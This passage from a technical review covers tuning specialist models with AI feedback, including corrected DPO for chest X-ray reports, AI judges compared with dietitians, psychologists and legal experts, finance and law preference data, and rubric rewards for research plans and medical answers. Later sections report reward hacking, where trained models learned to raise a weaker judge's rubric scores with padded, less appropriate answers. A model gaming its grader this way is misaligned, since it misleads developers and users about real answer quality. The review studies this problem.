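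This works only if the cases radiologists mention resemble the ones they omit, which would not hold if they mentioned large effusions and omitted small ones. The researchers therefore applied the correction separately to seven narrower findings, such as a mild enlargement of the heart or a small effusion on one side. To estimate $\alpha$, they trained a classifier to separate images with a mention from the rest. In CheXpert, an estimated 9–17% of the images without a mention of a given finding showed it.

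### What the correction added

In a controlled test, the researchers took X-rays with known labels and hid some of the positive ones. A model trained with plain DPO detected 68% of enlarged hearts with 30% hidden, compared with 77% with none hidden. With the correction, it detected 78% with 30% hidden and 80% with none hidden. The conditions were ideal, because the researchers gave the method the true value of $\alpha$ and hid cases at random.

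The main comparison used archived reports unchanged. The table gives F1 scores for LLaVA-Rad, one of three vision-language models in the study. GRPO's reward was RadCliQ, which combines several measures of similarity to the archived report.

| Test data | Finding | Base model | SFT | GRPO on RadCliQ | Plain DPO | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion | 0.845 | 0.877 | 0.854 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
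| CheXpert | Atelectasis | 0.728 | 0.633 | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.743 |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart | 0.743 | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.726 | 0.736 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pleural effusion | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.855 | 0.860 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Atelectasis | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.865 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Enlarged heart | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.688 | 0.732 |

Across the three models, three findings and two datasets, the correction improved on plain DPO in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. Plain DPO gained 0.025 on average, and the correction added another 0.017. For pleural effusion on CheXpert, nearly all the improvement came from plain DPO and the edited pairs. For enlarged hearts, plain DPO made results worse, and the correction recovered only part of the loss.

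SFT on the archived reports lowered LLaVA-Rad's scores for atelectasis and enlarged hearts on CheXpert, as expected if the model learned to copy the omissions. But SFT did better on findings that the pairs didn't target. Its F1 score over all 14 CheXbert labels on CheXpert was 0.747, compared with 0.675 for the base model and 0.695 for corrected DPO. On MIMIC-CXR, SFT lost this advantage and scored below the base model.

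The comparison is not quite fair to GRPO. GRPO's reward covered the whole report, while the DPO pairs focused on the three findings tested. GRPO also learned from a fixed set of reports written before training, which removes much of the advantage of an online method. It still matched corrected DPO on atelectasis and beat it on enlarged hearts for LLaVA-Rad on CheXpert.

F1 rose partly because the model reported findings more often. On CheXpert, corrected DPO raised the share of cases of the three findings that LLaVA-Rad detected from 73% to 79%, but its specificity, the share of absent findings that it correctly didn't report, fell from 89% to 82%. F1 ignores correctly reported absences, so it can hide this drop. A hospital would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed effusion.

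The F1 scores also rely on labels from archived reports and use only cases where the report says whether the finding is present, so they can't show whether the model now finds what radiologists left out. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues used 500 X-rays with labels from five radiologists. The correction recovered more omitted cases of atelectasis than plain DPO did, but no more omitted cases of enlarged heart. The omitted cases of enlarged heart looked measurably different from the mentioned ones, so the method's main assumption failed for the finding that reports omitted most often. The researchers also caution that 500 cases are too few to establish a consistent improvement.

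## Dietetics, mental health, finance and law: AI judgement against specialist judgement

Hein and colleagues could score a model's X-ray reports against radiologists' archived ones. Dietitians and therapists have no such archive of good answers to every question a client might ask, so an AI judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Its feedback can teach a field's standards only if it has already learned them. A simple check is to show the judge and some specialists the same pairs of answers and count how often they agree.

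### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgements with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for each field, about topics such as food allergies and depression, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. The specialists chose the better answer overall, then answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate. GPT-4 did the same task twice, first with a plain prompt and then with an "expert persona" prompt that told it to act as a dietitian or psychologist. Both the specialists and GPT-4 saw the answers in random order.

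| GPT-4's agreement with specialists | Dietetics, plain prompt | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, plain prompt | Mental health, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |

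The specialists agreed with each other on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. GPT-4 agreed with them less often in both fields, but the samples are small. The 4-point gain from the persona amounts to one prompt out of 25. Each narrower category had about ten questions per field, so the fall in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% comes from about three questions.

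The comparison may also understate the gap between GPT-4 and the dietitians. The overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers compared GPT-4 with one combined verdict per prompt. A combined verdict is easier to match than one person's because individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose each dietitian matches the profession's view with the same probability $p$ on every pair. Two dietitians then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and setting this to 0.75 gives $p \approx 0.85$. On that assumption, GPT-4's 64% should be compared with 85%.

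The explanations for the choices are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas the specialists wanted short, well-organised answers. One psychologist pointed out that too much information could needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The specialists also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 did not flag, such as an answer that used a few vague symptoms to tell the user which disorder they probably had.

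Szymanski and colleagues then gave the prompts to ten lay people per field. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, and 76% with the expert persona. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's judgements resemble lay people's because developers mostly use lay people's preferences to tune models. They did not test this explanation, and the difference between lay and expert agreement is less certain than their P value of less than .0001 implies. In dietetics, GPT-4 agreed with lay people on 20 prompts (80%) and with dietitians on 16 (64%), a gap that could easily be chance. But if the researchers are right, a developer who uses such a judge to label dietary advice will get labels closer to customers' opinions than to dietitians'.

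### Newer judges

GPT-4 is now an old model to use as a judge. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports 66% to 96% agreement with experts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The tasks differ too much to attribute the improvement to better judges alone, and agreement depends heavily on how researchers count it. In one of the studies, a judge reached 83% when it had to match at least one expert but only 51% when it had to match the majority.

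Raw agreement can also be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and an expert each call 85% of conversations harmful, they will agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, even if their verdicts are unrelated. An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of only 0.37. *MHSafeEval* (2026) contains a real case of this kind. On 100 counselling dialogues, a judge agreed with two experts 77.9–86.8% of the time, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39.

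AI judges do better when they are given a written standard. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several AI judges marked answers to 101 professional tasks against expert-written checklists. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. The checklists already specified what a good answer should contain, so the judges needed less expertise than they would to choose between two answers unaided.

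An AI judge's low agreement with specialists may reflect disagreement among the specialists rather than poor judgement by the AI. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. The test had just ten pairs, but it shows that some comparisons are hard for everyone. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement among experts rating emotional support depended on the question. Their kappa was 0.80 for how well replies soothed the user but only 0.40 for how far the replies endorsed the user's position. *Thomson* (2026) warns that inconsistent expert labels make any validation of a judge against them unreliable.

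The legal results are mixed. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 cases to check an AI judge's assessment of model-written appeal judgments. The AI judge's scores correlated well with theirs on whether the verdict was consistent (0.77), but less well on the facts (0.45). *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) gave models a harder task, judging whether selected passages were enough to explain the outcome of a human-rights case. Llama and Mixtral reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and the models often disagreed on the same document. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 30 documents.

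Some AI judges also tend to be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models showed appropriate uncertainty when a question lacked necessary information. On 50 answers, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) describes how such leniency can arise. Its AI judge gave credit for empathy when a reply contained only stock phrases, and sometimes graded the model's private reasoning as if the user could see it. The judge also seemed relatively weak at assessing risk in conversations about suicide.

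### Random errors and shared bias

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 preference pairs and gets 70% of them right. Then 700 pairs push the model towards the better answer and 300 push it towards the worse one. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so the net push equals that of 400 correct pairs, or 40% of the push from perfect labels. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of the initial signal remains.

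The effect of an AI judge's errors on the model depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose specialists would prefer the more detailed answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300. Two judges could each be right on 70% of these pairs but get different pairs wrong.

| Pairs | Judge with random errors | Judge that always prefers detail |
|---|---|---|
| 700 in which the detailed answer is better | 490 right, 210 wrong | 700 right, 0 wrong |
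| 300 in which the short answer is better | 210 right, 90 wrong | 0 right, 300 wrong |
| Net push on the 300 pairs | 120 in the right direction | 300 in the wrong direction |

With random errors, the model still learns when to be brief, but more slowly. If the developer collects 100 times as many pairs, the net signal grows 100-fold while the random variation grows only about 10-fold. As a rough rule, a signal at 40% strength needs about six times as many pairs (1/0.4²) to be as reliable as one at full strength. With the biased judge, more data only strengthens the model's preference for longer answers.

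Random errors also limit how strongly the model learns a preference. If 70% of the labels correctly favour one kind of answer, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. If 95% do, it is lowest at 2.94. These figures assume that the model learns what the pairs have in common, which it may not. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai, the DPO policy memorised randomly flipped labels completely, so errors that would average out in a larger dataset can still harm a model trained on a small one.

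Adding judges helps only if their errors are independent. The majority verdict of three independent judges, each right 70% of the time, is right 78.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, it is still right only 70% of the time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* makes this point about its four judges, whose agreement would show consistency but not correctness.

A single agreement rate can't distinguish these cases. A developer would need to have specialists label some pairs for each important kind of question, such as those from anxious users or those that should end in a referral, and then check whether the judge's errors cluster. The ten or so questions per category in Szymanski and colleagues' study are too few for this.

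### Investors' judgement at Bridgewater

AI judges lack some standards because no one has published them. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater, described how it had trained a model to reproduce its investors' judgements about documents. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service Bridgewater used, published the account in its news section.

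The model had six tasks. Three concerned relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The fourth was to distinguish documents with only recurring content from those that also contained new analysis, and to find where that analysis ended. The last two were to find where the boilerplate begins in documents and in emails.

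Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy with a simple description of each task. Instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised the average to the mid-70s. For example, a small company's stock market listing is financial news but rarely interests an investor who follows whole economies, so the experts added a label for articles that are relevant but uninteresting. With the experts' instructions, the best model reached 78.2%, below the 80% that the investors wanted. A developer who used that model as a judge on these tasks would have got about 22% of the labels wrong.

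Bridgewater first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong, and models trained on them did poorly. The researchers then sent only the doubtful cases to experts, whose time was expensive.

1. They trained a model on the vendors' labels.
2. The model labelled the same documents again.
3. Where the model and the vendors disagreed, an expert decided.
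4. The researchers used the corrected labels for training and tested the final model on separate documents.

This is a good way to find scattered errors, because a model learns a general pattern more easily than exceptions to it. But the method can miss consistent errors. If the vendors' staff had marked every small stock market listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same. The model and the staff would then agree, and no expert would see those documents. Also sending experts a random sample of the uncontested documents would help catch such errors.

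The base model was Qwen3-235B, an open model. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct labels, so no AI judge was involved. Plain GRPO raised its average accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below the best frontier model, and three changes to the recipe brought it to 84.7%. The first was to alternate between tasks, with each batch of examples covering only one. The second was CISPO, a loss that caps how much weight any one token can have in an update. The third was a form of on-policy distillation, with the reward

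$$r = \text{reward} - \beta \cdot \text{avg}\big(\log \pi_{\text{student}} - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

This resembles the usual KL penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The teacher is an earlier version of the student rather than a stronger outside model. Every 20 steps, the current student replaces the teacher if its validation accuracy has reached a new high.

| Recipe | Average accuracy |
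|---|---|
| Full recipe | 84.7% |
| Without alternating tasks | 72.2% |
| Without CISPO | 74.6% |
| Without distillation | 72.4% |
| With the base model as a fixed teacher | 81.6% |

The full recipe made 29.8% fewer errors than the best frontier model, at less than a thirteenth of the cost per task. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the score by at least 10 points, to below that frontier model's, so expert-corrected labels were not enough by themselves. The article gives no score for the full recipe with the vendors' original labels, so the value of the experts' corrections is unknown. It also doesn't give the number of test documents or compare the result with SFT on the same labels.

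Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Thinking Machines Lab sells the training service, and Bridgewater says in its own version of the article, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, that it aims to build an artificial investor. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation, and PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* adds that nobody has independently verified them. The answers counted as correct also reflect one firm's preferences, and another fund might want the articles that Bridgewater's investors skip.

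### Synthetic pairs in finance

A cheaper approach is to start with an acceptable answer and have a model make it worse. *Direct Preference Optimization Using Synthetic Data* (Pavlyshenko and Bulka, 2025) did this with answers from a public finance dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each answer by leaving out important information, adding often irrelevant material, or changing the tone. The original became the preferred answer and the rewrite the rejected one, with no AI judge comparing them. This gave about 33,000 pairs.

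Pavlyshenko and Bulka tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and had GPT-4 grade its answers from 1 to 5. On question answering, the untuned model scored 4.77, the fine-tuned model 4.67 and the DPO model 4.89. DPO more than reversed the loss from fine-tuning, but its lead over the untuned model was only 0.12. They report no DPO results for the other five tasks, which include sentiment analysis and questions with supporting documents.

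The pairs also don't test financial knowledge directly. None of the three kinds of rewrite is designed to introduce a financial error, such as a wrong interest rate or a misread balance sheet. A model could learn to tell the answers apart by their completeness and tone alone, or by traces of GPT-4o's style. No finance specialist graded the results, so they don't show whether the advice became more accurate. The rejected answers might be more useful if they contained mistakes that accountants or analysts actually see, provided that specialists had checked the originals.

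### Synthetic pairs in law

For the legal models SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B, an AI judge chose the preferred answers. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Mixtral models on more than 500 billion tokens, mostly legal text. After SFT, they used DPO on two general preference datasets and on synthetic legal scenarios. A large Mixtral model compared the answers to these scenarios for factual accuracy, relevance and logical coherence.

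The table shows average accuracy on LegalBench-Instruct, a set of legal reasoning tasks based mainly on US law.

| Starting model | SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-54B | 59% | 65% |
| Mixtral-54B with continued legal pretraining | 66% | 73% |

DPO's gain of 6 or 7 points is large compared with the 1.6 points that the best preference method added to UltraMedical's smaller model. But the SFT baseline was weak. Without legal pretraining, it scored 5 points below Mixtral's own instruction-tuned version, at 64%, so DPO may have been fixing general instruction-following. Colombo and colleagues also report no run with only the general pairs, so the legal pairs could account for most of the gain or almost none of it.

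DPO's effect also varied by task. It lowered scores on some tasks that required the model to interpret legal text, often because longer answers caused errors in the program that extracted the model's choice. Colombo and colleagues list legal conclusions and rhetoric among the areas that improved, but their table shows that DPO lowered the score on 62.5% of the conclusion tasks and 55.6% of the rhetoric tasks. They don't report having lawyers check either the synthetic pairs or the finished models' answers. The benchmark can show that a model classifies more clauses correctly, but it doesn't test whether the model's advice to a client is sound.

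Reliable labels don't guarantee an improvement either. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for Taiwanese law. Each preference pair marked the correct answer as preferred and the model's own output as rejected. Both DPO and ORPO made the SFT model worse on all three tests.

| Test | SFT | SFT then ORPO | SFT then DPO |
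|---|---|---|---|
| 662 bar and judicial exam questions | 28.6% | 25.4% | 24.5% |
| 242 questions from a law journal | 33.5% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| 1,854 legal questions debated at High Court symposia | 53.1% | 45.7% | 43.9% |

The exam questions have four options, so DPO left the model at the level of guessing. The 9-point fall on the symposium questions is far too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suspect the way they built the pairs, rapid overfitting or poor training settings, but had too little money to test these explanations. They don't say whether they removed pairs in which the model's own answer was already correct. Keeping those pairs would have taught the model to avoid some right answers.

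Their $\beta$ of 0.01 may also have contributed. To reach a margin of 0.5, the model has to change the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by 50, compared with 5 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. A change that large could easily damage other abilities, especially when the answers are short.

Legal experts took part in this study, but they never graded an answer from the DPO model. GPT-4 Turbo divided the reference answers to 40 criminal-law essay questions into four parts, and experts from a law school evaluated the result. GPT-4o then graded other models' essays against those references. Chen and colleagues did not include the DPO and ORPO versions in the essay test.

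## Research plans: rewards from AI-graded checklists

An AI judge that hasn't learned a field's standards may still be able to apply them from a written checklist, like those in *PRBench*. Since 2025, many developers have used such checklists, called rubrics, as rewards for online reinforcement learning. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can add detail to a reward when an answer key exists, but they are harder to use on tasks without one. Writing a research plan is one such task, because nobody can carry out every study a model proposes to score it.

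### From a checklist to an update

A person or a strong model writes a list of items for each prompt, and a judge marks every answer against the list. If item $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the mark $c_j$ is 1 or 0, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If all checklist items have equal weight, the reward is the share of items that the answer satisfies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a rubric whose only item is a check against the known answer is a verifiable reward.

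Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about a headache again, and the model writes three answers. The rubric has four items of equal weight.

| Item | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains when to contact the warfarin clinic | No | Yes | No |
| Explains when to get emergency help | Yes | Yes | No |
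| Reward | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus the group's average | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The last row gives the advantages GRPO would assign. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, they become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The update makes answer B more likely, even though it recommends ibuprofen alongside paracetamol, and makes answer C, which is curt but safe, less likely.

Weighting the checklist items can reduce this problem. Gunjal and colleagues give essential items a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the ibuprofen item is essential, the clinic item optional and the other two important, the rewards become 0.89, 0.63 and 0.37, and the advantages 0.26, 0 and −0.26. The model no longer learns to give answer B, but B still outscores C.

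### Goals and checklists from published papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. Most of the researchers worked at Meta. The model receives a research goal with its constraints and must propose a method for reaching it.

1. Llama 4 Maverick read a published paper and drafted up to three examples. Each had a research goal, 15 rubric items and a reference solution.
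2. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each rubric to ten items and picked the best example from each paper.
3. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote eight plans for each goal without seeing the rubric.
4. A frozen copy of the same Qwen3 model marked the plans, with the rubric and the reference solution in its prompt.
5. GRPO updated the model without a KL penalty. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the final plan exceeded 750 words or broke the required format.

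The researchers did this separately for three domains. They had 6,872 training examples from machine-learning conference papers and 6,573 from preprints on the online archive arXiv, in eight subjects from physics to economics. The third set came from peer-reviewed medical papers.

One goal was to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some rubric items repeated requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others covered features that were not in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documents. These items gave the judge information that the writer lacked, so a copy of the writer could still provide useful feedback as the judge.

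For each item, the judge had to list which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, and the item counted only if the list was empty. The guidelines, which were the same in all three domains, require the plan to meet every part of the item, give specific details, contain no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and stay consistent throughout.

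### The experts' verdict

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts assessed each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each assessment. The experts preferred the tuned model's plan 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan.

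This is some of the best evidence for AI feedback in a specialist field, because the judging model was no stronger than the model writing the plans, and qualified people graded the results. The tuned model's plans were more thorough and more complicated. They won 77% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

The researchers also tried SFT on the reference solutions, using a smaller Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, SFT lowered the share of rubric items satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning with the 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 29.7%. The SFT model copied the style of the reference solutions but ignored even explicit requirements.

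The reference solutions were vague summaries by Llama 4 Maverick that scored only 24.1% themselves, so this was not a fair test of the stronger-teacher objection. GPT-5-Thinking wrote far better plans than the tuned 30-billion-parameter model, and SFT on those plans might have done better than the rubric rewards. Goel and colleagues argue that self-grading is still worth studying because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger grader. That developer also has no stronger teacher to write plans for SFT.

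### From medicine to machine learning

The researchers had no human experts for the medical and arXiv goals. They instead used a jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which graded plans with the same rubrics and guidelines. The table shows the average of the three jurors' scores for the 30-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Machine-learning goals | arXiv goals | Medical goals |
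|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 25.6% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| Tuned on machine learning | 31.4% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Tuned on arXiv | unclear | 30.6% | 40.9% |
| Tuned on medicine | 29.8% | 32.1% | 45.0% |

The published table gives the arXiv model identical scores on machine-learning and arXiv goals, which looks like a copying error in one cell. The models improved by 23%, 12% and 14% in relative terms within their own domains. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–22%, which fits these averages, but its results section gives 10–15%.

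Goel and colleagues report that the medicine-tuned model also improved in domains it had not trained on, with relative gains of 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on arXiv goals. It beat the arXiv-tuned model on arXiv goals, perhaps because not all the arXiv training papers had been peer reviewed. It had also trained for 140 steps, compared with 100 for the other two models. By contrast, training on machine learning or arXiv raised the medical score by only 3–4%.

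The shared guidelines probably explain much of the transfer. A model that has learned to specify and justify each step of a clinical study can do the same for a physics experiment. Using a judge with only the seven guidelines, and no rubrics for each goal, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 12.0% to 20.9%, half the gain from the full method. The results by subject also fit this explanation. The medicine-tuned model gained 7.2 points in quantitative biology, which overlaps with medicine, but also 6.4 in economics and 6.2 in physics. Transfer does not require rubrics, however. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) improved mathematics and coding by training on chat prompts with a reward model.

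The jury applied the same guidelines as the training judge, so some of the transfer may reflect a better fit to the marking scheme rather than better science. The jurors also compared whole medical plans without marking rubric items. GPT-5-Thinking preferred the tuned model's plan in 61% of cases and Gemini in 69%, but Claude did so in only 29%. Claude's result is hard to interpret because, on machine-learning plans, it agreed with the majority of experts only 50% of the time, compared with about 75% for the other two jurors. Medical researchers would have to read the plans to settle whether the tuned model's are better.

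### When the training judge's score kept rising

Longer training did not keep improving the plans. Goel and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 mark plans throughout the machine-learning run as a check on the weaker judge. The scores from the frozen Qwen3 copy rose steadily, but from about step 120 Claude's scores stopped rising with them. This is over-optimisation, in which a model learns to raise its judge's scores without improving its answers.

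The separate marks for the seven guidelines show where it happened. Early in training, lack of specific detail was the most common violation, and both judges saw it improve. After about step 140, the Qwen3 copy still rewarded extra detail but Claude no longer did, and the plans began to include superfluous steps. The marks for cost and effort improved with the Qwen3 copy as judge but got worse with Claude. The human experts' low ratings for feasibility suggest that Claude was right. The researchers used the model from step 100 for their main machine-learning results, so their success depended partly on having a stronger evaluator to help them decide when to stop training.

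*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why it is informative when a weaker judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores fall. If the weaker judge were just consistently too lenient, it would add roughly the same amount to every score, which couldn't make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions. The answers must therefore have changed in a way that exploits the weaker judge.

A single strong judge can also be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as its check, and counts an item as satisfied only if all three agree that it is. The panel members' marks match those of human graders about as well as human graders' marks match each other. Because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, it can expose marking errors but not requirements that the rubric leaves out.

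### Checklists for medical answers

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubric rewards to train Qwen 2.5 7B on medical questions. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but one essential rubric item required the answer to recommend only about 150 over the first four hours. The judge, GPT-4o mini, could mark this item without knowing why the full dose is risky.

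The researchers also compared rubric rewards with simpler methods. They trained on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others. For the rubric rewards, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up separate marks.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
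| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, AI-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rating with a rubric did 8 points better than plain rating, but so did showing the judge a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats reference-based rating, but its 0.3-point lead is far too small to support that. Using the reference answer to write the rubric added another 4 points, and these AI-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones.

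Weighting by importance made little difference in another test, where the score was 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. GPT-4o mini was also the evaluator in the study's main experiments, so the gains may partly reflect its grading tendencies.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, studied how much physicians add to AI-written rubrics. For 7,034 medical questions, physicians chose the better of two answers and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from their choice. Physicians then revised the drafts in up to three rounds. The researchers compared training Qwen3 4B on the drafts with training it on the revised versions. Qwen3 32B was the judge, and a separate model, GPT-4.1, was HealthBench's evaluator.

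| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 5.2% | 39.2% | 66.1% |
| AI-drafted rubrics | 46.9% | 21.2% | 39.2% | 85.3% |
| Physician-revised rubrics | 51.0% | 22.9% | 46.1% | 81.7% |

The last two columns come from another benchmark, LLMEval-Med. The drafts alone produced most of the gain on HealthBench's harder questions, while revising them accounted for about 40% of the gain on the full benchmark and all of the gain in reasoning. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000. The drafts also relied on physicians' preferences, so the comparison understates what physicians contributed.

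Before this, Lyu and colleagues had tried SFT on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote with HealthBench's rubrics in its prompt. The tuned model's score on the training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on new questions did not improve lastingly. This is evidence against the stronger-teacher objection, since GPT-5.1 was a strong teacher and had the rubrics. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers report only one learning rate and ran reinforcement learning on different questions.

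### Penalties for wrong statements, and a test against DPO

If a rubric gives 0 both for omitting a fact and for getting it wrong, an answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen scores the same on that item as one that recommends it. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 for a correct statement, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. Answer B in the warfarin example would then score 0.5, and its advantage would be 0 even with equal weights.

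Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with AI-graded checklists, again using Qwen3 32B as the judge. Three models independently wrote checklist items for each question, and a fourth kept only the items that all three supported. When all eight answers to a question had the same score, the judge compared them in pairs to break the tie.

| Training | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
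| Rubrics from one model | 23.6–26.0 |
| Rubrics that three models agree on | 32.7 |
| The same, with −1 for wrong statements | 36.4 |
| The same, with a DPO term | 17.5 |
| The same, with tie-breaking instead of DPO | 39.0 |

Adding the DPO term caused the poor result, since the version with neither DPO nor tie-breaking scored 36.4. The term's $\beta$ was 2, 20 times the common value of 0.1, and the researchers gave it no separate weight in the combined loss. The result is therefore little evidence of how DPO would perform as a stage of its own. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

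Most of the improvement was in rubric-graded answers. The average over the other five medical tests, mainly multiple-choice exams, rose only from 53.9% to 54.3%, and the IFEval score for following exact instructions fell from 87.3% to 74.7%. The tuned model slightly outscored GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench Hard, at 39.0 against 37.7, but scored 17.0% on MedXpertQA, where GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1%. It probably learned what graders look for in a medical answer rather than much new medicine. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) also claims that Qwen3 32B surpassed OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench Hard after training only on the grades it gave its own answers to easier HealthBench questions.

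### Higher scores, worse answers

Quality can even fall while the rubric score rises. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training on clinical consultations with a reward that adds up the rubric items satisfied. Coverage, which the reward measured, rose by 5 points, but appropriateness, measured with criteria kept out of training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level.

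Two judges from other model families then compared the answers without any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all of them. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed in science.

The training judge's marking errors also contributed. After training, a judge from the same family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before. A stronger judge can catch these errors during training, but it won't detect a loss of appropriateness if it marks only the items the model is learning to satisfy. So the developer also needs to keep some criteria out of the reward, or have a clinician read the answers without the checklist.

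## Training in one domain and testing in another

Goel and colleagues tested their research-plan models on fields outside the training data, which few specialist projects do. A claim that gains from tuning hold across domains can mean several things. Suppose a hospital uses AI feedback to tune a model on cardiology questions.

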